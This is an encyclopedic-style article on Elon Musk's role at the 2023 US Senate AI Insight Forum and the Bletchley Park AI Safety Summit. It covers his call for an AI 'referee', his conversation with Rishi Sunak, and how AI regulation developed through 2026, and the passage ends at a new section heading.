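# Elon Musk at the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forum and the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

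## The two meetings and Musk's position in 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owned the social network X (formerly Twitter), took part in two government meetings on artificial intelligence (AI). The first, on 13 September, was an AI Insight Forum in Washington, one of nine closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held that year to inform senators about AI before they wrote laws on it. Musk called for a "referee" over AI companies around the time of the forum. The second was the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Around the time of the summit, Musk discussed the future of AI with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and defended the decision to invite China.

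The summit dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2023, the usual marker for the frontier was GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Superintelligence, which Musk calls "digital super intelligence", is further off and means AI far more capable than any human. An existential risk is a danger to humanity or civilisation as a whole. In 2017, Musk contrasted this kind of risk with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which he said had hurt some people within society but never society itself, according to *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript on the legal blog e-Discovery Team.

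### Warnings, OpenAI and the case for regulation

Musk's public warnings about AI go back to 2014. Pastis (2023) recounted in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* that he was an early investor in DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In June 2014 he said he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not for profit, and in August he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to CBS News. That October he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that he was "increasingly inclined" to want some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, published a fuller version of the remarks, in which he compared developing AI to summoning a demon that the summoner feels sure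 he can control.

The following year he helped found OpenAI. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) described it as a non-profit research company. Musk also signed a letter about the danger of an AI arms race.

Musk made his fullest early argument for regulation on 15 July 2017, when he told US state governors at their summer meeting in Rhode Island that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Part of his reasoning concerned timing. He said governments usually set up a regulatory agency years after bad things happen and the public protests, and over the industry's resistance. He argued that society could live with that delay for cars and food, but that a government that waited for AI to cause harm would act too late.

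The other part concerned competition. Musk argued that a company that holds back while its rival builds AI gets crushed, and its shareholders will ask why it is so slow. No company can risk stopping alone, so regulators have to make "all the teams in the game" pause together and let them proceed once the regulators are satisfied that it is safe. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees aircraft and also regulated his rockets. He thought hardly anyone would abolish it and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

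Some of the governors doubted that government should regulate a technology that was still taking shape. Musk replied that government should first gain "insight" into the state of the research, according to NPR's report in KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. The technology news site GeekWire understood him to want a federal agency immediately, with insight as its first task. He repeated the point more mildly on a Tesla earnings call that August, in remarks printed in full in Korosec (2017), *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. He said that insight was different from oversight, and that government should understand what was going on and then decide which rules public safety required. He also said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

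The same order of steps, insight before oversight, returned in 2023, with the same ambiguity about how much power the government would have. In the July speech, regulators could hold up every company until they were convinced, while in the August call the government would begin by watching. Musk did not say in 2017 how the government would go from watching companies to having the power to hold them up.

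Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would remove a potential conflict of interest. Years later, when Musk was suing the company, OpenAI published a harsher account. OpenAI said he had demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive in the autumn of 2017, and had said in January 2018 that OpenAI was sure to fail unless it merged into Tesla. This is OpenAI's side of a dispute in which it was being sued, but both explanations could be true.

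From then on Musk was one of OpenAI's louder critics, especially after it created a for-profit arm in 2019. Microsoft later invested about $13 billion, and Musk came to regard OpenAI as "effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

### The pause letter and xAI

On 9 March 2023 Musk registered the company X.AI in Nevada, with himself as sole director, according to the state filing described in Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). By 29 March the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, and Kahn (2023) named Musk among the most prominent. The total later passed 30,000.

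The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree on one quickly. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. Their demands of lawmakers included new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The signatories said they were not seeking a halt to AI development in general.

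Musk publicly launched xAI on 12 July, less than four months after the letter. The company listed twelve staff, including Musk. All were men, and most had worked at Google or DeepMind. Its stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential dangers from AI, was an adviser. On 14 July, in an audio discussion on Twitter, Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, noted that the start-up had no products yet. The company aimed to safely develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can understand or learn the tasks that humans can.

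Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member and co-founder of another competitor, Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a call for a six-month pause while accelerating one's own effort. The dates give his criticism some support, since Musk had registered the company before the letter appeared and, according to a Financial Times report that Metz and McBride cite, had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project by April.

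However, the letter covered only the training of systems beyond GPT-4, and a new company could hire researchers and buy chips without crossing that line. Building AI while asking for a general stop is also consistent with what Musk had told the governors in 2017, that without a regulator, a firm that stops alone loses. But a latecomer who wanted the leaders to pause for six months would have behaved in much the same way, so the dates don't show which motive he had. They do show that Musk came to both meetings as a critic of how companies were developing AI and as the owner of one of those companies.

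### The Senate forum of 13 September

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, 2023). He argued that Congress had decades of experience with subjects such as health care and defence but almost none with AI, where even the experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He said an ordinary hearing, with opening statements and five minutes of questions from each member on a different issue, would be too slow because the technology would have changed by the time Congress acted. He proposed to bring developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers' representatives together around one table to do "years of work in a matter of months".

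Schumer meant the forums to educate senators, not to replace the Senate's committees. The week before the first forum, he told the Senate that the committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI and would still write the bills (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*). A Judiciary subcommittee held a conventional hearing on AI the day before the first forum, and a full transcript of it exists.

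No such transcript exists for the forum. Miller (2023) pointed out in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that what is known about it comes from official statements, leaks and what participants told the press. Schumer and three co-hosts, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, hosted 22 guests in the Kennedy Caucus Room. The guests included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Bill Gates, formerly of Microsoft. Miller estimated that around 60 percent of the guests came from well-known technology companies. Representatives of civil rights and labour groups also attended. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies bias in algorithms, was the only academic.

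More than 65 of the 100 senators came to listen. The hosts kept out the press and the public, which senators of both parties criticised. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). With 22 speakers, the opening statements alone would have taken more than an hour. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that the organisers had planned two three-hour sessions, the first with all the guests and the second with deputies standing in for some of the executives.

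The other senators could not question the guests. Schumer told the senators in his opening remarks, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, that their job was to "listen and learn". At a hearing, a senator could have asked Musk on the record how he reconciled his warnings with xAI, or what powers he wanted a regulator to have. Only the moderators could ask such questions at the forum, and there is no public record of whether they did.

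The first session covered elections and deepfakes, high-risk uses of AI, jobs, national security and privacy. Schumer held a separate session on "doomsday scenarios", the subject closest to Musk's long-standing worry, on 6 December, the last day of the series. Musk was not among that session's 17 participants.

### The Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November

The British meeting was more international and had a narrower subject. Bletchley Park, north of London, was the site of Britain's codebreaking work in the Second World War and has a place in the early history of computing. Ministers had set five objectives for the meeting, which they reviewed a week later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wanted governments and companies to share an understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to agree on a process for international cooperation. They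 also wanted to settle what individual companies should do about safety, find areas for joint research, and show the good that AI could do.

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, includes 120 governments and organisations: 27 governments besides the host, 40 entries from industry, 46 from universities and civil society, and seven multilateral bodies. The list covers institutions, so it does not show how many people attended. Musk's company appears as "XAI", alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list also includes the Chinese government, whose invitation was controversial, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent.

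The main diplomatic result was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk agreed to by 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. It was non-binding and created no regulator. It set out the signatories' first shared understanding of frontier AI and its dangers. They agreed to keep building a shared scientific understanding of those dangers and to develop policies in response, with each country acting on its own assessment of risk. They also said that the companies and other organizations developing frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. In the discussions around the Declaration, participants considered misuse, loss of control over AI systems and sudden leaps in capability especially pressing, but they disagreed about which risks should come first.

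The British government also launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test advanced models and research their safety. Participating countries committed, "depending on their circumstances", to developing state-led evaluation of AI. Companies at the summit agreed to support independent testing of their next models and to work with the Institute on testing them before public release. Ministers mentioned no legal duty to keep these promises in their account to the UK Parliament.

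The government also commissioned a report on the state of the science from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who, like Musk, had signed the pause letter. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one.

Before the summit, the government published an overview of good safety practice, and seven companies published their own safety policies in response: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which had launched publicly less than four months earlier, was not among them.

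## The call for an AI referee

Musk called for a referee while speaking to reporters outside the Senate forum. None of the attendees quoted by reporters remembered him using the word inside.

### Inside the room and outside it

Most of the people who reported what Musk told the senators did so anonymously. One told Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, that Musk spoke off the cuff and described AI as a great source of good that also put civilisation at risk. Musk advised the senators to worry less about self-driving cars than about "deeper AI", and spoke of data centres big enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence hard to comprehend today. Another attendee told Kang of the New York Times that Musk said, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off." According to Nightingale, in *Elon Musk warns AI poses 'civilizational risk'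 to society*, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican speaking under her own name, told NBC News that Musk had warned of a "civilizational risk", and she called this a "60,000-foot level remark". These fragments contain no proposal from Musk on how to regulate AI.

In filmed remarks to reporters after the three-hour morning session, Musk said the key point of the meeting had been that "it's important for us to have a referee". He compared this to sport, where games are better when someone makes sure that the players obey the rules and play fairly (FOX Business, *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*, 2023). He was summing up a discussion, so he or another guest may well have raised something similar inside. When a reporter asked whether AI was going to kill us all, he said he hoped not, and that the chance was low but "above zero". He also wanted government to be "proactive rather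 than reactive" (Sankaran, *Elon Musk warns of 'civilisational risk' posed by AI at historic gathering*, 2023), but thought Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate AI. Mike Rounds, one of the forum's Republican hosts, agreed, telling reporters, "We're not ready to write the regs today" (Fung, *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*).

Schumer and Musk gave slightly different accounts of the forum's one vote. Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that "every single person" raised a hand (Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT*). Musk said he believed "almost everyone" did. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, also remembered the vote as unanimous, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). The difference hardly matters, because the question was so broad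 that supporters and opponents of AI licences could both say yes. Miller noted that nobody at the forum proposed or promised even a voluntary commitment.

### A department or a prediction

Reports differ on whether Musk asked for a new part of government. CNBC wrote that he "called for a federal department of AI" in a story preserved as Newsio's *Elon Musk calls for federal department of AI after Capitol Hill summit* (2023). Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* repeated the claim, citing CNBC. SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) reported that he supported a government agency.

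His words, in the transcript in Grabien's *Elon Musk*, were more tentative. He began with "I don't know what exactly", suggested "perhaps a Department of AI", and then said that a regulatory agency "that stands on its own", like the FAA or the FCC, was "likely at some point". According to the news summary on OODA Loop, he added that government had created regulatory agencies before, and that this one would make sure companies acted safely and in the public interest. Musk clearly asked for some kind of oversight, but he only suggested a department and predicted an agency. Later that day he met Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, who had argued that no new agency was needed. Musk then told reporters that there should be "some regulatory structure" (The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023)).

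The agencies he named have different powers. The FAA has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies. CNBC's version mentions the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which mainly makes companies disclose information and punishes those that mislead investors. A regulator built like the FAA could keep an AI model off the market, while one built like the SEC would mostly make its developer disclose information. Musk did not say which he had in mind. Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises* pointed out that both the FAA and the SEC had reprimanded him.

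It is also unclear how much the forum discussed an agency. Cantwell said there was "no discussion" of whether AI needed a new agency, though several people suggested giving more oversight to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Schumer said the morning group had voiced a variety of opinions on whether a new or an existing agency should oversee AI (NBC Bay Area). Perhaps Cantwell meant that the guests stated their positions without debating them.

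### Insight before oversight

Musk also told the reporters that government should start by forming a group to understand the situation, not by "jumping in at the deep end and making rules". Proposed rules would come next, then objections from industry, then "sort of a consensus", and finally the agreed rules would become law or regulation. This is the order he had recommended in 2017, with the later steps filled in.

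The case for Musk's sequence is that legislators who do not understand a technology tend to write bad rules for it. But because law comes last, the group that is supposed to gain insight would have no legal right to see anything. Either the companies would have to let it in voluntarily, or Congress would have to pass an earlier law giving it access. The consensus step is also unusual, because American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and have to consider the comments, but do not need the industry's agreement. If Musk meant "consensus" strictly, any large company could hold up a rule by continuing to object, which would be hard to reconcile with his 2017 warning about acting too late.

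Lawmakers had also dealt with AI well before the forum, and the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* disputed the idea that they were "starting from scratch". In the same week, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, were promoting a framework that included a referee in the form of an independent oversight body, which could audit certain AI systems before licensing them. Musk did not mention the proposal in any of the remarks that reporters quoted.

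### Three versions of the referee

In September, Musk most likely meant a government agency when he called for a referee. Its powers would depend on which of his examples it followed, but all of them can enforce rules. The rules would come from the sequence described above, in which industry first objects and then agrees.

By 1 November, at Bletchley Park, Musk was describing the referee as an observer. He told reporters that the aim was an independent "third-party referee" who could watch what leading AI companies were doing and "at least sound the alarm", James of Reuters reported. He did not say whether this body would belong to a government, and he did not give it any power to stop a company. He told the Press Association that officials would later write proposed rules "in concert with the AI companies"; City A.M. published the report as *Elon Musk says AI one of the ‘biggest threats’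 to humanity*. He also said many people in AI worried that government would "jump the gun" on rules, but he thought this unlikely.

A day later he told Rishi Sunak that government should be the referee. But he added that insight, and the ability to "highlight concerns to the public", would be "very powerful" even without firm regulations or any means of enforcement (Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*). Sunak replied that he hoped "we can do better than that".

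The versions can be read as stages, with the observer becoming the agency once there are rules to enforce. Musk never made that connection, however, and the early stages are weak if he is right that no company can stop alone without falling behind. A public warning would embarrass a company, and might drive away customers or prompt lawmakers to act, but its rivals would still be racing to build AI.

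Musk's comparison with sport has a similar weakness. He told the Press Association that the way to find fair rules was to ask "what do all the teams in the game think". Club owners do vote on the rules in many professional leagues, but referees in those leagues can also send a player off, which the observer he proposed on 1 November could not do. More importantly, bad rules in football mostly harm the teams and make matches dull to watch, whereas Musk had told reporters in Washington that AI was "potentially risky for all humans everywhere". On that view, most of the people at risk are not on any team, and they need someone to represent them when the rules are written. The FAA, which he had held up as a model in 2017, represents the public better, because aircraft manufacturers advise on its rules but cannot veto them.

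### Objections

Senators' first complaint was about secrecy. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, objected that the press was shut out and that senators had to sit and "ask no questions". Hawley skipped what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and asked why the Senate would invite "the biggest monopolists in the world" to give advice in private. Schumer answered that closed doors allowed an "unvarnished" debate in which nobody would "play to the press". His defence has some merit, since a guest may admit more in private. He also said that later forums would probably be public, but they were closed too.

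Another complaint was about who was invited. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit critical of the industry, put the guests' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Confino (2023) observed in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that the executives' recommendations largely followed their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after Meta had released a free model. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, however, told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organisers had taken a lot of care over balance and that the room was "as balanced as it could be", but she wondered which voices senators would listen to.

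Raji disagreed with Musk about priorities. She tried to draw attention to harms that AI was already causing. After Musk had spoken about the end of civilisation, she questioned the safety of self-driving cars and named Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system under scrutiny after several drivers had died. An attendee told Kang that Musk did not respond. A person can worry about both kinds of danger, and a death on the road is no evidence against a larger risk later. But Musk had just advised senators not to worry about self-driving cars, and whatever his motive, that advice suited Tesla, which he ran and which was selling the technology.

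Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, objected to licences, arguing in his prepared remarks that a licensing regime would "inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents and limit competition". He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and to hold both its makers and its users accountable. IBM had its own commercial reasons to oppose licences, but the argument is serious because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more revenue. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. Miller reported that attendees at the December forum on doomsday scenarios, who included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, quickly dismissed the related theory that companies such as OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Krishna's objection applies to a referee modelled on the FAA, but barely to one who only observes.

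Musk also had an interest as the owner of xAI. On 3 November, the day after his conversation with Sunak, he announced that xAI would release its first AI to a "select group" the next day and said that in some important respects it was "the best that currently exists" (Fortune (2023)). Critics had already suggested that he signed the pause letter to buy time to catch up with OpenAI, according to *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

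The charge fits some versions of the referee better than others. If Krishna was right, a strict licensing agency would have hurt a newcomer like xAI more than OpenAI or Google. An observer without powers would have burdened xAI very little, and a rule-making process run with "the teams" would have given it a say in the rules. Musk did move from the agency towards the observer as xAI's first product came closer. But that shift appears in only three remarks over seven weeks, and he had already argued in 2017, long before xAI existed, that insight should come first, so his later conduct is better evidence.

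### What became of the proposal

On the day of the forum, Schumer said that legislation should take months, not years. Eight months later, on 15 May 2024, he and his three co-hosts published a 31-page policy roadmap (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). They wrote in the *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* that they had wanted to help the Senate understand its policy choices. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, a figure one guest had raised at the first forum. They left the writing of laws to the committees and did not propose an AI regulator, so the Senate had finished the first step of Musk's sequence. In reactions that Tech Policy Press collected, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who took part in the second forum, compared the result to the work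 of a student who needed "a passing grade".

The White House went further in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The order was legally binding and gave officials some of the insight Musk wanted. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, the nearest federal equivalent to Musk's observer has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, which tests models by agreement with their developers.

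Congress has been slower, and its members were still introducing and considering AI bills in February 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Binding duties came from the states instead. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek fines if they don't. But developers don't need approval from a California official before releasing a model.

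Britain came closer to creating the referee Musk described on 1 November. The AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, publishes some of its test results. Unlike the neutral third party Musk wanted, it is part of the government. Companies volunteer their models for testing, and the institute cannot block a release. Sunak had hoped to do better than insight without enforcement, but he became content with it. In November 2025 he said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because the companies were working well with the researchers in London (Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). But a voluntary arrangement is less useful when a company does not want to cooperate, which is when a referee matters most.

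### Musk's record since 2023

Musk's strongest act in favour of regulation came on 26 August 2024, when he wrote on X that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53. He called it a "tough call" that would upset some people. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and it would have allowed the attorney general to sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Musk's support is the best evidence that he meant what he said in 2023, because the bill would also have bound xAI once its models passed the threshold, although a bill that OpenAI opposed was not entirely against his interests.

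After that his record became more mixed. In February 2025, while he was leading Trump's drive to cut federal spending, he called on the United States to "delete entire agencies", in a speech that also touched on the dangers of AI (AP News' *Elon Musk calls for the US to 'delete entire agencies'* (2025)). He was talking about government in general, not AI oversight in particular. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but criticised other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. That December xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Both decisions are compatible with wanting a referee for catastrophic risks and little other regulation. The lawsuit is harder to reconcile with a general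 belief in insight, since the law requires disclosure.

By September 2026 his emphasis had changed. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, Musk said that new technologies should be "default legal", and that heavy regulation, especially in the EU, slowed innovation and favoured established companies over start-ups. The source for these remarks is a forum user's summary of the video, *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), but Knudsen (2026), in *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer*, also reported his criticism of Europe's AI rules and noted his earlier warnings about the technology. Krishna had made a similar point about start-ups when arguing against licences in 2023. "Default legal" is also the reverse of the FAA's approach, which requires certification first.

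Musk still wanted some oversight. Later that month he proposed that AI companies check one another, but the other companies declined, according to *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026). This goes further than asking companies what the rules should be, because they would also check compliance. Rival engineers would understand the systems better than most officials could in 2023, but they would also be inspecting a competitor's secrets and have a reason to find fault.

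Cooperation between rivals also carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business was then called, on 18 September 2026. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. These are only allegations, but they point to a practical reason for having a government referee. Companies that agree on limits among themselves can face antitrust claims, and they would have a much better defence if they were obeying limits set by law.

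## Musk at Bletchley Park and in conversation with Rishi Sunak

Hours before he flew to Britain for the summit, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the biggest danger was an AI that turned out "anti-human", perhaps by accident. He was thinking of people like Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who wants humans to stop having children for the sake of the planet. Musk claimed that some people at technology companies share this view and that an AI they programmed might try to cause human extinction (Wright, 2023, *Elon Musk: AI could pose existential risk if it becomes 'anti-human'*). As a sign of bias, he said that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump, though a political bias, even if real, is far from a wish to end humanity.

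He also told Rogan that AI might be more dangerous than a nuclear bomb, which is illegal to build in a back yard. Taken literally, the comparison implies a ban on building advanced AI without permission, which is much stricter than anything he asked for at Bletchley. He said of the pause letter he had signed in March that he never thought people would actually pause.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

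A photograph in The National's *The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park* (2023) shows Musk at the opening plenary session on the first day. That day he told the Press Association that AI was an existential risk and "potentially the most pressing one", given how fast it was advancing. According to City A.M., he reasoned that humans are not stronger or faster than other creatures, only more intelligent, and would soon face something far more intelligent than themselves. He was not sure that anyone could control such a thing, but thought people could "aspire to guide it". His argument explains why superintelligence would matter so much, but it doesn't show that such a system would be hostile or how soon it would arrive.

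Musk told fellow attendees that governments should not rush out AI laws, according to two sources cited in *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. He suggested that companies using the technology were better placed to find problems and could pass what they learned to lawmakers. Euronews (2023) quoted him as warning against "charging in with regulations that inhibit the positive side of AI".

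It is less clear whether Musk returned on the second day, when Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies. Korn wrote in CNN's *Elon Musk sees an AI future where ‘no job is needed’* that Musk was present throughout. But Sunak, asked about Musk at the closing press conference, said he was delighted that Musk had been "attending and participating yesterday". xAI took part in the second day's sessions, so Musk may have sent someone else.

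### The evening at Lancaster House

After the summit closed on 2 November, Sunak interviewed Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London, before an invited audience of business leaders and AI experts. Nobody broadcast the interview live, although it is sometimes described as a livestream. Downing Street kept television cameras out and released its own footage, according to the BBC's *There will come a point when no job is needed*. City AM's *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak* gave 9pm as the planned time for posting the recording on X. A New Statesman reporter wrote that other broadcasters had to take their pictures from X. The Irish Times gave the interview's length as 40 minutes and The London Economic as 50.

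Accounts conflict on whether journalists could ask questions. Korn wrote that they did, but the BBC reported that only guests from the technology industry could. The New Statesman's reporter, who sat in the back rows with the rest of the press, also said that journalists could not. Korn probably mistook the guests' questions for reporters' questions.

Skeptic published the most convenient text of the conversation, but its editors tidied the wording, sometimes changing the meaning, and their version ends before the exchange about robots. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Musk calling himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", where Skeptic's text reads "somewhat concerned". In Skeptic's version, Musk also asks whether superintelligence poses a risk to the public, while Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* quotes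 him as stating that it does.

Some experts objected before the event. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the AI literacy group We and AI, found it "deeply depressing" that the government would look up to X, and said Musk had failed to make Tesla's self-driving technology safe. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, thought a prime minister interested in serious policymaking "would have invited different people". Both spoke to PoliticsHome for the article *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*. PoliticsHome also commissioned a poll in which 55 percent of the British public said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

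Critics afterwards complained mostly about Sunak's manner. The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* quotes Sam Coates of Sky News, who described "40 minutes of softball questions", and the Guardian, which compared the prime minister to an "eager chatshow host". In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, judged that Sunak had given up too much control over the framing and let "blithe assertions" about work go unchallenged, though he thought the summit had met its narrow aims.

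Sunak had defended the choice of guest to the BBC the day before. He said that Musk had invested in AI, developed it, and talked about its risks for over a decade, and that countries would need to work with AI companies. That is a good reason to have Musk at the summit, but it does not explain why the prime minister should interview him on Musk's own platform with the press silent. When a reporter asked whether the conversation was not being streamed live for fear of what Musk might say, Sunak answered by praising Musk's long interest in AI.

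### How likely, and how bad

Musk was more cheerful with Sunak than he had been the day before. He said AI would most likely be a force for good and create "a future of abundance", but that the chance of it going bad was "not zero percent". He compared AI to a magic genie that can grant any wish, and pointed out that such stories usually end badly. This danger differs from the one he described to Rogan, in which extinctionists build an AI and give it a terrible goal. The genie does what its owner asked for, and the owner discovers too late that the wish was a mistake.

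"Not zero" could mean one in a million, but at the end of the conversation Musk was more precise, saying AI was "80% likely to be good, and 20% bad". He gave no calculation and did not define "bad", which might cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction. But a 20% chance of anything near extinction would easily justify calling AI a pressing existential risk, so his alarm is compatible with his optimism about the most likely outcome.

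Musk argued that government should step in to protect public safety. Most software does not need a regulator, he said, because an app that crashes on a phone is "not a massive catastrophe", but superintelligence could endanger the public. He presented himself as used to regulation, since Starlink, SpaceX and Tesla all deal with regulators, and said he disagreed with fewer than one percent of the rules. He admitted that AI companies would find regulation "annoying".

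The New Statesman doubted that figure, noting that Musk had spent years fighting regulators and had tweeted less than a month earlier that civilisation was "being slowly strangled to death one regulation at a time". A businessman can accept nearly every individual rule and still think there are too many, but the one percent he rejects may also include the expensive ones.

The test is sensible, but someone has to find out which AI models are dangerous, and Sunak wanted to do this by testing them before release. He told Musk that a government has to prepare for potential risks as well as definite ones, and that officials needed to examine models during training because even their developers do not know what a new version will be able to do. Earlier that day he had said that companies should not "mark their own homework". Musk had told the summit that companies were better placed to find the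 problems. Both could be right, because developers know their systems best but also lose the most from a bad test result.

### The testing agreement and xAI

Musk's company xAI was one of ten companies that endorsed the agreement on testing, along with ten countries and the European Union, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The Financial Times report in The Irish Times left xAI off its list of signatories, but that list was not meant to be complete.

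The participants wanted models tested both before and after release, but no company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date or to hold one back if it failed testing. Sunak defended the lack of binding rules by saying that regulation should be "empirically based" (Forrest, 2023, *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*). The opposition Labour Party said it would introduce binding requirements.

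xAI released its first model to selected users two days after the agreement. Britain's AI Safety Institute could hardly have tested it, since the institute had only just opened and its first task was to build an evaluation process. Other companies were slow as well. In the spring of 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given the institute access to their coming models.

In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, xAI was one of 16 companies that promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Its clearest step on the pre-release testing it had endorsed at Bletchley came two and a half years after that first summit. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft would let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before public release.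 Developers often give the centre versions with some safeguards removed, so that its staff can see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

### Open models and the value of a delay

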